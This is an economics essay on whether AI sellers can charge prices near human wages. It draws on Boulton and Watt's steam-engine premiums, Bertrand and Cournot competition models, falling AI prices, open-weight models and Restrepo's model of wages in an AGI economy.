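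The full model includes effects that the example leaves out. A higher fee reduces demand for skilled workers, so their wages fall as well. It also lowers national income, because the payments go abroad, and reduces the number of firms and the variety of products. Unskilled wages rise slightly in money terms, but usually by less than prices. If employers in the rest of the economy can easily substitute skilled and unskilled workers for one another, both groups lose, but if employers need them in fixed proportions, unskilled workers may gain.

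At the frontier, the firms that adopt AI are no better off than if they had kept their workers, and the supplier gets the benefit. A country whose citizens owned the supplier and spent its profits at home would lose less. Athey and Scott Morton say the assumption that AI is imported may still be a useful approximation wherever those profits don't spread widely. Their model doesn't predict a monopoly. It also treats all the firms in the sector as identical, so one set of fees can take the whole gain from every buyer.

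### A third of the coal

James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton sold a machine that saved coal rather than labour, at a price based on the savings. Cornish tin and copper mines pumped out water with Thomas Newcomen's steam engines, which burned a lot of coal that had to be shipped from Wales. In 1769 Watt patented a more efficient engine. The best Newcomen engines raised up to 10 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal, according to Nuvolari (2001), *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*. Watt's raised 18 million at first and later 26 million.

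Boulton and Watt supplied drawings, supervision and a few parts at cost, and the mines paid for everything else. The partners profited from an annual premium equal to a third of the money the mine saved on coal. Going from 10 million to 26 million implies a 62% cut in coal use, which would make the premium about 21% of the old coal bill. The mine would then spend 59% of its old coal bill on coal and the premium together.

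Boulton and Watt's capture rate was one third. An AI seller that took a third of the gap between its $5,000 cost and the $70,000 ceiling would charge about $26,700, a price ratio of 27%. That is somewhat above Amodei's ratio and far below par. Boulton and Watt's patent gave them more protection than any AI seller has today, yet they left two-thirds of the saving to their customers, who had to pay for the engine from that share.

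Measuring the coal saving was difficult because a mine with a Watt engine no longer had an old one to compare it with. William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* (1844) describes how the two sides agreed on a committee, which tested older engines at the Poldice mine in 1778. Watt used coal figures from Poldice to estimate what a Newcomen engine of equal power would have burned, and a counter on the new engine recorded its strokes. *Engine Dues*, a modern reconstruction of the method, calculates a premium of about £65 a year for one mine. Its figures imply a coal saving of only 15%, so they are more useful for showing the procedure than the amounts.

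The mine owners never fully accepted the calculation. They complained that the premiums were highest in winter, when there was most water to pump and least ore to sell, and that they learned what they owed only after they had run it up. From 1780 the partners began to base their charges on cylinder size, and eventually they set a fixed annual sum when they signed the contract. Human work is harder to measure than coal, and a seller who charges a share of a salary would run into the same trouble within a few years, once nobody employs a person in that job and the salary has to be guessed.

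The price lasted as long as the patent, which an Act of Parliament had extended to 1800. The patent covered every engine with a separate condenser, Watt's main improvement, and the partners used it to hold back rivals, including Jonathan Hornblower, who had developed a different engine in 1781. *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, by Smiles, recounts how mine owners demanded lower dues and threatened to buy from the Hornblowers instead. Boulton refused, and described the fight as "Boulton and Watt against all Cornwall". The threat was weak because the Hornblowers hadn't yet got an engine to work satisfactorily. Some mines installed pirate engines anyway, and the partners sued and won completely in 1799.

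A year later the patent expired. The mines stopped paying premiums and ordered nothing more from Boulton and Watt, who called their agent home. Cornish engineers later began publishing the performance of their engines and mostly didn't patent their improvements. Average efficiency rose from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the mines no longer owed anyone a share of the coal they saved.

The partners did better outside Cornwall. By then factories were their main market, and Mises Daily, which is hostile to patents, acknowledges that they could still charge substantially more than other makers because they had been first. A seller's reputation can keep its price above its rivals' for a time without legal protection, though, judging by Cornwall, this works badly with customers who resent what they have been paying.

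### Human prices for work done by AI

The company that charges the human price for AI's work doesn't have to be an AI developer. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output*, a study of how AI's work could go missing from economic statistics, defines "captured" output as work that people used to do, that AI now does, and that still sells for as much as before. In its example, a company pays an outside provider $10,000 for an HR service. If the provider replaces its staff with AI and still charges $10,000, the sale still counts towards GDP and only the jobs and wages disappear. If the company instead does the job itself with $10 worth of tokens, measured GDP falls by $9,990, although the same work gets done.

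In the first case, the client pays the full human price for AI's work, as the wage-bill argument assumes. But if the provider's tokens also cost about $10, the developer receives a thousandth of the $10,000 price and the provider keeps the rest. Work done by AI can therefore sell at high prices while companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI earn little revenue from it. To collect the $10,000 themselves, they would have to sell the finished service and compete with their own customers.

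According to SemiAnalysis, output is captured only if the provider has "genuine market power". Otherwise, the client learns of a $10 version or another provider offers the service for $5,000. Prices can then drop very quickly. In SemiAnalysis's example, the price of a basic will fell from $400 to $150 over thirty years, and one now costs about $0.50 to produce with AI.

A provider might keep its price because it holds the client's records, because the law requires a licence, or because it accepts liability for mistakes. SemiAnalysis ranks the evidence that AI can take over a job. The strongest would be an insurer covering the AI's mistakes, followed by a firm successfully defending AI's work in court. It had found no examples of either. Until insurers are willing to cover the work directly, an accountant who signs off on AI's work and accepts the liability is selling protection that $10 of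 tokens doesn't include.

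## The case that competition will push the price down to AI's own cost

Suppose two companies sell AI that settles insurance claims equally well, and a year's work costs each of them $5,000 to supply. One charges $70,000, the most the insurer would pay if its only alternative were a clerk. The other can win the contract at $65,000, so the first offers $60,000, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is so close to $5,000 that another cut would lose money. The clerk's pay affects only the opening price, so if clerks' wages doubled, the insurer would save more by using AI and the sellers would earn nothing extra.

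Economists call this Bertrand competition. Two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost if buyers regard their services as interchangeable and each seller has the capacity to take on the other's customers.

The market for AI models looked close to this in 2024. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, used a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same request. The top model, from OpenAI, would have beaten the second about 55% of the time and the fourth about 58%. They reported in their first draft, from September 2023, that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large lead over all other models. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs.

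The best-known version of this argument comes from the economics blogger Noah Smith. In *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?*, Smith (2025) argued that people who fear the owners of a few AI companies will end up with all the money overlook competition between those companies. He cited the companies' valuations as evidence. In August 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were together worth less than $1 trillion, which is hard to reconcile with a future in which they collect the world's wages. That evidence is weaker now because investors have become more hopeful, as Damodaran's $5 trillion figure for all AI businesses suggests.

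Smith's later post, *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about* (2025), compares AI with solar power and airlines, which are useful to nearly everyone but earn little for the companies that provide them. In this scenario, AI quickly starts doing the work, but its sellers still aren't paid much for it. Investors could also lose money if AI turned out not to be useful, or if its benefits arrived after the debts fell due, as happened to American railroads in 1873.

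DeLong (2025), in *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, considers the airline scenario the most likely. He expects prices to fall to short-run marginal cost, the cost of one more unit when the equipment is already in place. An airline with empty seats gains from any fare above the cost of the passenger's fuel and meal. Data centres have similar costs. If $3,500 of the $5,000 cost of supply pays for chips and buildings and $1,500 for electricity and other running costs, a seller with idle chips gains from any price above $1,500. Prices that low can't last, because nobody would replace the chips. In the long run, a competitive price also has to cover a return on the investment and the equipment's loss of value, which is how Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) model it in *Is Software Eating the World?*

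DeLong also thinks the largest technology companies have a reason to keep AI cheap. Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft earn their profits from search, advertising, shopping, phones and office software, and a successful AI seller could come between them and their customers. He expects them to respond as Microsoft did to the browser maker Netscape, "by giving good-enough substitutes away for free". This applies better to chatbots and office assistants than to, say, a system that runs an insurer's claims department, because none of the five has a business there to protect.

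### Between one seller and many

Most markets lie between a monopoly and all-out undercutting. The Cournot model, which Amodei invoked in his interview with Patel, covers that range.

Take a group of jobs that each cost the employer $100,000 a year. In some of them AI's work is as good as a person's and needs no checking, so an employer would pay up to $100,000 for it. In others it is worthless, and the rest are spread evenly in between. If AI sellers together want to supply a fraction Q of the jobs, the price has to be

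P = 100,000 × (1 − Q)

Supplying one more job earns a seller P − 5,000, but it also lowers the price slightly on every job the seller already has. The seller stops expanding when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when P − 5,000 = 100,000 × q, where q is its own share of the jobs. Adding this up for N equal sellers gives N × (P − 5,000) = 100,000 × Q, and the right-hand side is the same as 100,000 − P. Therefore

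P = (100,000 + 5,000N) / (N + 1)

| Sellers (N) | Price | Share of the jobs AI does | AI revenue as a share of the jobs' payroll | Each seller's gross profit, as a share of payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $52,500 | 47.5% | 24.9% | 22.6% |
| 2 | $36,700 | 63% | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| 3 | $28,750 | 71% | 20.5% | 5.6% |
| 5 | $20,800 | 79% | 16.5% | 2.5% |
| 8 | $15,600 | 84% | 13.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | $9,500 | 90% | 8.6% | 0.2% |
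| Very many | $5,000 | 95% | 4.75% | nothing |

With N sellers, the capture rate in this example is always 1/(N + 1), so a monopolist keeps half of the gap between AI's cost and the worker's, and five sellers keep a sixth. Revenue falls more slowly than the price because cheaper AI takes over more jobs. With five sellers, the price is close to Amodei's 20% of the human cost, but AI does 79% of these jobs, far more than his 25% market share.

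The price depends heavily on how sellers compete. Two sellers charge $36,700 in this model and $5,000 under Bertrand competition. Cournot's model fits better when sellers have to build capacity before they set prices, since a company whose chips are all busy gains nothing by cutting its price to attract more work. AI companies have to buy compute before they know what demand will be. Amodei told Patel that guessing next year's demand is "hellish", because a company that buys too much makes a loss. If several companies bought too much at once, they would have idle chips and a reason to undercut each other. While compute is scarce, the price can stay above the table's figures.

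### Farm machinery, computers and other innovations

Farm machines replaced most of the workers in what was once the largest industry, but the machines' makers didn't collect those workers' wages. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) uses this as a precedent for AI. In the eighteenth century, 80% to 90% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. By 2001, a combine harvester could process a million pounds of corn in eight hours. Yet farm-machine makers such as John Deere account for a tiny part of the economy, and real income per worker is about 25 times what it was in the late eighteenth century.

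Farmers who bought the machines also had to compete with one another, so the savings went into lower food prices. Corn sells for about ten cents a pound at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs around $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and shops, where people still do much of the work.

AI Frontiers makes the same point about computers. A smartphone can do about 500 billion multiplications in the minute a person needs for one, using electricity that costs about a five-thousandth of the person's pay for that minute. Yet American companies' investment in computer equipment and software, at its peak, is only around 4% of GDP. That share is still a large sum for investors, since 4% of this year's American GDP is $1.3 trillion and 4% of the world's would be about $5 trillion, roughly the annual revenue that Damodaran calculated AI would need in ten years. But thousands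 of companies share the spending on computers, and some of it pays for software that firms write for themselves.

AI Frontiers also raises an important exception to the farm precedent. If a machine is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, spending on it stays high and customers benefit little. Suppose AI costs $80,000 a year to supply in a job where a person costs $100,000. Competition can't push the price below $80,000 for long, so AI would sell at 80% of the worker's cost even though its sellers made almost no profit. A price close to the worker's cost therefore doesn't prove that sellers have pricing power.

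Economy-wide evidence also suggests that innovators keep very little of the value they create. In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations, based on nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. If a company that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep some of the gain, its price falls by less than its cost, so comparing productivity, prices and profits over time shows how much producers kept. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7% at first and that this share shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up.

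The total is so small because the innovator's share starts low and falls by a fifth each year. If an innovation saves $100 a year, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. After 16 years the innovation has saved $1,600, and the innovator has kept about $34. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators keep only a minuscule part.

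A capture rate of 2.2% would put the price of AI at about $7,100 in the running example, where AI costs $5,000 to supply and a worker costs $100,000. If AI did a quarter of the world's work at that price, sellers would take in about $1.1 trillion a year and keep about $310 billion after the cost of supply.

That is still a lot of money, and Nordhaus's figure may be too low for AI. It is an average over all productivity growth, including improvements that nobody could patent or sell, such as a better way of stocking a warehouse. By contrast, Boulton and Watt took a third of the coal savings while their patent lasted. The figure also counts profits but not the inventors' salaries, and his data end in 2001, before the large profits from internet search and smartphones. But neither Boulton and Watt nor the makers of smartphones faced a rival that gave a similar product away, as some AI developers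 now do.

### The falling price of a given result

Since 2023 the price of AI has fallen much faster than Nordhaus's averages suggest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the lowest cost, at different dates, of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on puzzles based on games. By the same comparison, the cost of computing fell six times more slowly and the cost of DNA sequencing four times more slowly.

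In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could get 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

A price tied to the worker's wage could not fall like this. In the formula p = c + capture rate × (w − c), a seller that keeps 16% of the gap between the wage and its cost never charges less than $16,000 for a $100,000 job, even if its cost falls to zero. Suppose an expert would charge $50 to answer one of the exam questions. o3's price of 30 cents was 0.6% of that, and Luna's price is 0.0008%. Even if o3 had cost as much as the expert, a 725-fold fall would leave Luna's seller with a capture rate of at most 0.14%. For this kind of work, wages have almost no effect on what buyers pay.

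Employers' bills haven't fallen 13-fold a year, however, and doing a job is different from answering exam questions. A claims department also pays for failed attempts, the software around the model and the people who check its work, and these costs may not fall as fast. Estimates for individual tests also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found token prices falling between 10- and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a separate study in which the cost of passing one mathematics test fell 24.5-fold a year, while the cost of passing a harder one fell only 3.2-fold.

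Some of the fall in price may come from companies selling below cost while investors cover the losses. Korinek and Vipra mention signs of such pricing in 2023. Roodman and Bye measure what buyers pay, and don't separate lower costs from thinner margins. Buyers get the same low price either way, but a subsidized price would rise once investors wanted their money back.

### Models that anyone can run

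Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so any firm with enough compute can sell access to it. The firms that host the model offer nearly identical products, so competition should push the price close to the cost of running it. A seller with a better model can charge more, but only as much more as the improvement is worth to the buyer.

In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Dubach (2026) gives the example of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.5-35B. In March 2026, it matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests and cost $0.10 per million input tokens, against $3.00 for Claude. Customers who kept paying 30 times as much may have valued things the tests don't measure, or may not have switched yet. Anthropic is more likely to be able to keep its higher price if the first explanation is right.

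Open models also follow closely behind the best ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. It concluded that a company would find it hard to keep an advantage with a fixed level of capability, so it has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' software.

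Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. A customer considering a cheap open model may find that OpenAI sells the same quality for a similar price. This is a good reason to expect OpenAI to keep its customers, but not to expect a high price, since it keeps them by charging less.

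Somebody has to pay for a model that its developer gives away. Meta released its Llama models free because it earns its money from advertising and wasn't among the leading developers. Korinek and Vipra describe its entry as competition pushing the price "all the way to zero". The technology executive Alvin Graylin argues in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026) that Chinese developers can make a profit at a tenth of American training costs even while giving their models away, and that they intend to make AI a commodity. If these companies stopped releasing free models, existing open models would remain available but would fall behind, and sellers of the newest models would have more room to raise prices.

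### Paying for development

If the price fell all the way to $5,000 in the running example, no company could pay to train the next model. Amodei illustrated the problem to Patel with made-up numbers. A model costs $1 billion to train, and the next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But the company also spends $10 billion that year training the successor, so it loses money overall even though its price is four times the cost of supply.

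Development costs can raise the price by limiting the number of sellers, though they aren't part of the cost of supply. Suppose the jobs in the earlier table have a total payroll of $10 trillion and a company has to spend $100 billion a year to keep its model competitive. Eight sellers would each earn about $111 billion before that expense, enough to cover it. A ninth would cut each seller's earnings to about $90 billion, so it would not enter. If development cost $400 billion a year, there would be room for only three sellers, and the price would rise from $15,600 to $28,750.

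Korinek and Vipra describe fierce competition but see a tendency towards concentration. A model is very expensive to build and cheap to reuse, which gives the largest seller an advantage, and one model can serve many industries. They also worry about tipping, in which a leading company's advantages grow until the market has room for few others, and about developers combining with the companies that supply their computing.

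Costs are rising so quickly that they could well keep new companies out. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that cost is growing fourfold a year. Yet new companies have entered the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had a model in the top three, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can compete.

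Amodei also mentioned that entry could become easier if AI systems could build new models themselves. The ability to make models might then spread through the whole economy, and no company would have much protection from competitors. He thinks this would happen well after very powerful AI arrives, and says it would turn every industry, including AI, into a commodity business. But AI that builds models could also make entry harder for a time, if the companies with the best models used them to improve faster than everyone else.

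### What being ahead is worth

The premium a better model earns over its rivals depends on how good they are. Suppose one company's AI is worth $70,000 to an insurer and a competitor's is worth $60,000, because a colleague has to spend more time checking its work. The competitor sells at its cost of $5,000, which leaves the insurer $55,000 better off. The better model has to leave the insurer at least as well off, so its price can't exceed $15,000, which is 15% of what a worker costs. If the competitor's AI can't do the job at all, the limit rises to $70,000.

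Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter soon after a model first reaches it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before competitors and better technology remove it. At 66% a quarter, a $20,000 price would fall to about $2,300 in six months.

Developers try to make the premium last by specialising. Amodei says models differ more from each other than cloud computing services do, even in the kinds of programming they do well, and Anthropic's accounts give his view some support. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, about 1.7 times the $10 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. Part of that spending went on training, so the ratio of revenue to the compute and infrastructure cost of serving customers was higher still. At least one leading developer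 therefore has healthy margins compared with 2024, when prices barely covered variable costs.

Anthropic's growth seems to have made Smith less sure of his position. A 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?*, says the rise of coding agents is changing the whole picture of competition and profit in the industry. In June 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $44 billion in about 16 months, Graylin attributed much of the growth to novelty, companies rushing to deploy agents and the lack of a close substitute, and he expected the effect to fade. It hadn't begun to fade by the third quarter, when annualized revenue was about $67 billion, though his explanation could still turn out to be right.

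Graylin also cites a study he wrote with two colleagues at Stanford, covering 51 companies that had deployed AI successfully. The three concluded that the difference between good and bad results "was never the AI model" and always the organisation. The median productivity gain was 71% at companies that let AI work alone and brought in people for difficult cases, against 30% at those that required approval at each step. Graylin takes this to mean that AI's customers get the benefit. The study does suggest that models are fairly interchangeable, but showing how much of the gain the companies kept would require figures on what they paid for AI.

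Leads in AI have not lasted so far, although a leader's larger customer base also brings in revenue and data for its next model, which might help it stay ahead. OpenAI led mostly unchallenged for three years, but by early 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, insiders nearly all agreed that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. The industry still had a leader earning a premium, but that leader was now Anthropic.

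### Old work and new work

The case for a competitive price is much stronger for work that AI could already do a year or two ago. Open models can do this work, so high development costs no longer protect sellers from competition. Even a company with a long lead would gain little from it, because customers don't need its newest model to sort invoices or answer routine questions. Amodei conceded a similar point when he said that a smarter chatbot doesn't help the average consumer much.

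All of the objections have some force for the newest capabilities. Few companies can afford to develop them, buyers have no cheap alternative, and a company that got far enough ahead could stay ahead. The price can then rise towards what the work is worth until competitors catch up. In fields where a better answer is always worth paying for, such as drug design or a large lawsuit, buyers may keep choosing the best model long after cheaper ones are good enough for everybody else.

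Sellers therefore need a steady supply of new work to keep their prices up. Amodei's $3 trillion figure is based on AI doing a quarter of the world's work at 20% of the human cost. If the price of that work fell 13-fold in a year, as the price of reaching a given test score has, the same work would bring in about $230 billion. To stay at $3 trillion, sellers would have to earn nearly all of it from work AI couldn't do the year before, or sell 13 times as much of the work it could.

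## The case that wages will fall to meet the price of AI

The running example has so far assumed that a worker costs $100,000 a year whatever the price of AI. But an employer who can get the same work from AI for $20,000 won't keep paying a person $100,000 for it, and anyone who wants to keep the job will have to accept about $20,000. AI would then cost as much as a worker, as the wage-bill argument supposes, but only because wages had fallen.

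Under the law of one price, two things that buyers regard as identical can't sell for different prices in the same market for long. If AI and people are perfect substitutes, so that buyers don't care which does the work, the wage and the price of AI have to meet. If the AI also needs $15,000 of checking and setup, the wage can stay $15,000 above its price, so a person competing with a $20,000 AI can still earn $35,000.

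Whether wages fall to the price of AI or the price of AI rises toward wages depends on how much AI is available. Suppose 1,000 people do a job that pays $100,000. If AI sellers have enough compute to do all of the work at $20,000 per worker replaced, workers must match that price or leave. If sellers have only enough compute to replace 100 people, employers still need the other 900. They go on paying those workers close to $100,000, and an AI seller can charge nearly as much per worker replaced.

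The wage also depends on what other jobs the workers could get. Claims handlers who can earn $60,000 driving buses won't handle claims for $20,000. They will leave, AI will handle the claims, and bus drivers' pay will fall somewhat as more people apply for their jobs. Wages in general can fall to the price of AI only if AI can do most other jobs too.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models the stage before that, when AI can replace only some workers. In the model, the pay of those workers, such as customer service agents and routine coders, equals the price of AI and falls with it. The pay of nurses and managers, who neither compete with AI nor build it, rises in line with GDP. Engineers who can build AI gain the most, because AI companies and other employers compete for them. If engineers account for half the cost of building AI, each doubling of AI's productivity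 quadruples their pay relative to that of the workers AI replaces.

People are the only input to AI in this model, so under competition every dollar spent on AI becomes someone's wages. A monopolist would charge more and sell less AI, so the replaceable workers' pay would fall by less, but the economy would also produce less. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, by contrast, a higher fee saved no jobs.

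Wages may not fall if people and AI are imperfect substitutes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) finds that better AI raises wages unless employers can replace people with AI much more easily than standard estimates suggest.

### An economy where compute can do any work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies the one-price argument to a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of economically valuable work with compute, including physical work done by computer-controlled machines. Some of that work may still be expensive because it takes enormous amounts of compute.

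For each kind of work,

work done = labour + compute / α

where α is the amount of compute needed to do one person's work. A unit of compute could be a kilowatt of data-centre power for a year. If bookkeeping has an α of 10, a firm with three bookkeepers and 20 units of compute gets the work of five bookkeepers.

The most a bookkeeper can earn is therefore α times the price of compute. If α is 10 and compute costs $2,000 a unit, the wage can't stay above $20,000, because the firm would buy 10 units of compute instead. If compute costs $10,000 a unit, the wage can be as high as $100,000. The bookkeeper is equally productive in both cases, and the limit changes only because the compute that the bookkeeper saves has a different price.

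Restrepo applies the same formula to work where people want a human touch. An AI therapist that is available at any hour and uses vast amounts of compute might make up for not being human, so he treats therapy as work with a high α. If some customers would refuse an AI therapist at any price, α would be infinite and the formula would put no limit on a human therapist's pay.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs in order to keep growing. Either people and machines do more and more of it, or its price rises without limit. His examples include growing food, producing energy, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity without holding the economy back or becoming extremely expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

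AI eventually does at least part of all the bottleneck work, however much compute it takes. Suppose automating a power-station inspector's job takes 1,000 units of compute (an α of 1,000), which costs $2 million a year at $2,000 a unit. Employers would not automate the job while inspectors earn $150,000. But if the economy keeps adding power stations and the number of inspectors is limited, their pay keeps rising. When it reaches $2 million, AI takes on the extra inspections and the inspectors' pay stops rising, so wages in this job rise to meet the price of AI.

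Once AI does all the bottleneck work, compute and people no longer need each other. Before that, more computers usually make an accountant more valuable, because somebody has to supply the judgement that the computers lack. Afterwards, in the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

output = A × (compute + α × number of workers)

where A is the value of the goods that one more unit of compute produces, and therefore its price. Adding compute increases output, but does nothing for the people working alongside it. Each worker adds A × α, the value of the compute that would otherwise do the job, and that is the wage.

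People who can do several kinds of work choose the one that would take AI the most compute. A person who could do either filing (2 units) or advising (10 units) advises, and earns 10 × A. People in supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than the compute to do it would cost, which is why they still do it.

### Comparative advantage

Under the principle of comparative advantage, two countries gain by trading even if one is better at producing everything. People often conclude from this that there will always be work for humans after AI. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect Restrepo's chapter to a version of this argument in which people are like ants and AGI is like us. On this version, trade with ants can be useful however weak they are, because the stronger side always has other uses for its time.

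Restrepo accepts that AI and people could trade, but not that they would each stick to separate jobs. If people did all the work of one kind and AI all the work of another, AI's output would keep growing while people's would not, and the economy would end up short of whatever people produced. A large enough trading partner produces both goods and sets their relative price, and with enough compute, AI is large enough to do this.

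Matthew Barnett makes a simpler objection in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI. He argues that comparative advantage guarantees people can find something useful to do, but not that the work pays enough to buy food.

Noah Smith allows for this in his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He writes that people could keep well-paid jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of compute or legal restrictions on the land and energy that data centres can use. In Restrepo's terms, such a limit keeps A high, which keeps the value of a person's work high.

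### Gradual falls and sudden ones

Restrepo describes two ways an economy could reach this point, depending on whether compute or knowledge is scarce. In both, he assumes that all work is a bottleneck and that adding compute to one kind of work makes people more valuable in the others.

When compute is the limit, people already know how to automate a job but don't have enough compute to make it worthwhile. AI takes over the tasks that need the least compute first. Imagine a bookkeeper whose job consists of data entry (2 units of compute), reconciling accounts (5 units) and advising clients (10 units). With invented prices, the wage might move like this:

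| Stage | Price of a unit of compute | Bookkeeper's wage |
|---|---|---|
| AI starts to take over data entry | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| The last bookkeepers leave data entry | $27,000 | $54,000 |
| AI starts to take over reconciliation | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| The last bookkeepers leave reconciliation | $18,000 | $90,000 |
| AI starts to take over advising | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| Long run | $10,000 | $100,000 |

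While bookkeepers are moving out of a task, their wage falls at the same rate as the price of compute. Once they have all left, their wage rises again, because growing output makes the remaining tasks more valuable. When AI takes over the last task, they have no better-paid task to move to, so they stay and earn 10 times the price of compute from then on. In this example, the wage never drops suddenly and ends well above where it started. Restrepo proves that total wages across the economy rise throughout such a transition.

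When automation is limited by algorithms rather than compute, firms automate a task as soon as somebody works out how. Suppose compute costs $2,000 a unit. AI already does the data entry and reconciliation, and bookkeepers earn $150,000 as advisers because nobody else can do that work. Then a new model comes out that can advise clients. If it needs ten units of compute to do one bookkeeper's work, at a cost of $20,000, the wage drops at once from $150,000 to $20,000.

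The earlier discoveries could have raised or lowered bookkeepers' wages, since each one crowds them into fewer tasks but also makes the economy richer. Only the last discovery is certain to lower their wages. Workers may get little warning, because a large wage premium for the last human task can make the occupation look safe.

In the gradual case, the wage meets the cost of AI just as AI becomes worth using, so sellers never have a large gap between w and c to capture. In the sudden case, the gap is $130,000 on the day the new model appears. If only one company knew how to automate advising, it could charge close to $150,000 until competitors caught up or enough displaced bookkeepers offered to do the work for less. Rents for AI chips have risen over the past three years, which suggests that compute is the tighter limit now.

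### What happens to payroll

In Restrepo's model, the economy grows at the same rate as compute. Wages stop rising at A × α, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. He takes his title from this result, arguing that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that hardly anyone would notice if they did so in an AGI economy.

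The share falls as compute outgrows what Restrepo calls human compute, the amount it would take to do everybody's work. Suppose total wages stay at today's $60 trillion once AI can do all the bottleneck work. Income then divides like this:

| Compute, as a multiple of human compute | Wages | Income of compute | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 trillion | $60 trillion | 50% |
| 10 | $60 trillion | $600 trillion | 9% |
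| 100 | $60 trillion | $6,000 trillion | 1% |

In this economy, payroll would be far too low an estimate of AI's potential market, since AI's income can be ten or a hundred times payroll while people still earn as much as before. Most of that income pays for work that nobody did earlier. Calculations based on market share and price ratio are no longer useful because they divide up a fixed amount of work.

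How soon this could happen depends on uncertain numbers. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, and 10^21 for all the world's computers in 2023. If a worker's job takes as much compute as a brain, replacing 3.6 billion workers would take 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^27 operations a second, or 3,600 to 3.6 million times the 2023 total. The world's computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023. At that pace it would reach the low end of the range in the early 2040s and the high end in the late 2050s. Spending on AI has sped up since 2023, which would bring these dates forward. AI may also need much more or much less compute than a brain.

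The income also may not reach companies like Anthropic. Restrepo treats AGI as a recipe that anyone can use, so all the payment goes to whoever owns the computers. The AI price p equals the cost of supply c, and the wage w has moved to the same level. The price ratio is therefore 1, as it would be if AI were priced like a worker, but there is no gap between w and c for a seller to capture. A developer that rents its computers would earn nothing beyond its costs, however much work its models did.

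Labour's share can stay well above zero if people will pay for work because a human does it. Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel about an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued a print by a human artist far above one made by AI. With 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value and the AI print lost none. Imas thinks the same preference could keep people in many jobs that AI could otherwise do, such as that of a doctor who delivers a diagnosis.

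Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, expects spending on such work to remain a small share of the total, though he admits it could go either way. Singers still get a negligible share of spending because people found new things to buy. A Mongolian in the distant past, told about automation, might have wrongly predicted that people would soon have all the yogurt and horses they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers.

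### Can everyone's wages fall?

Restrepo doesn't conclude that workers get poorer. He proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, using a thought experiment.

If 1% of all workers, with the same mix of skills as everybody else, moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what 1% of the workforce earned before AI arrived. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers had been adding to it, which is their current pay. In a competitive market, production is already as efficient as it can be, so moving them can't increase total output. Their current pay must therefore be at least as high as their old pay.

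The bookkeeper's income can fall from $150,000 to $20,000, but the average worker's can't fall that far, so other workers must be gaining. In an economy with only one kind of work, nobody's wage would fall. If a person produces $100,000 worth of goods a year and 10 units of compute can do the same, firms would bid the price of compute up to $10,000 a unit, and the wage would stay where it was.

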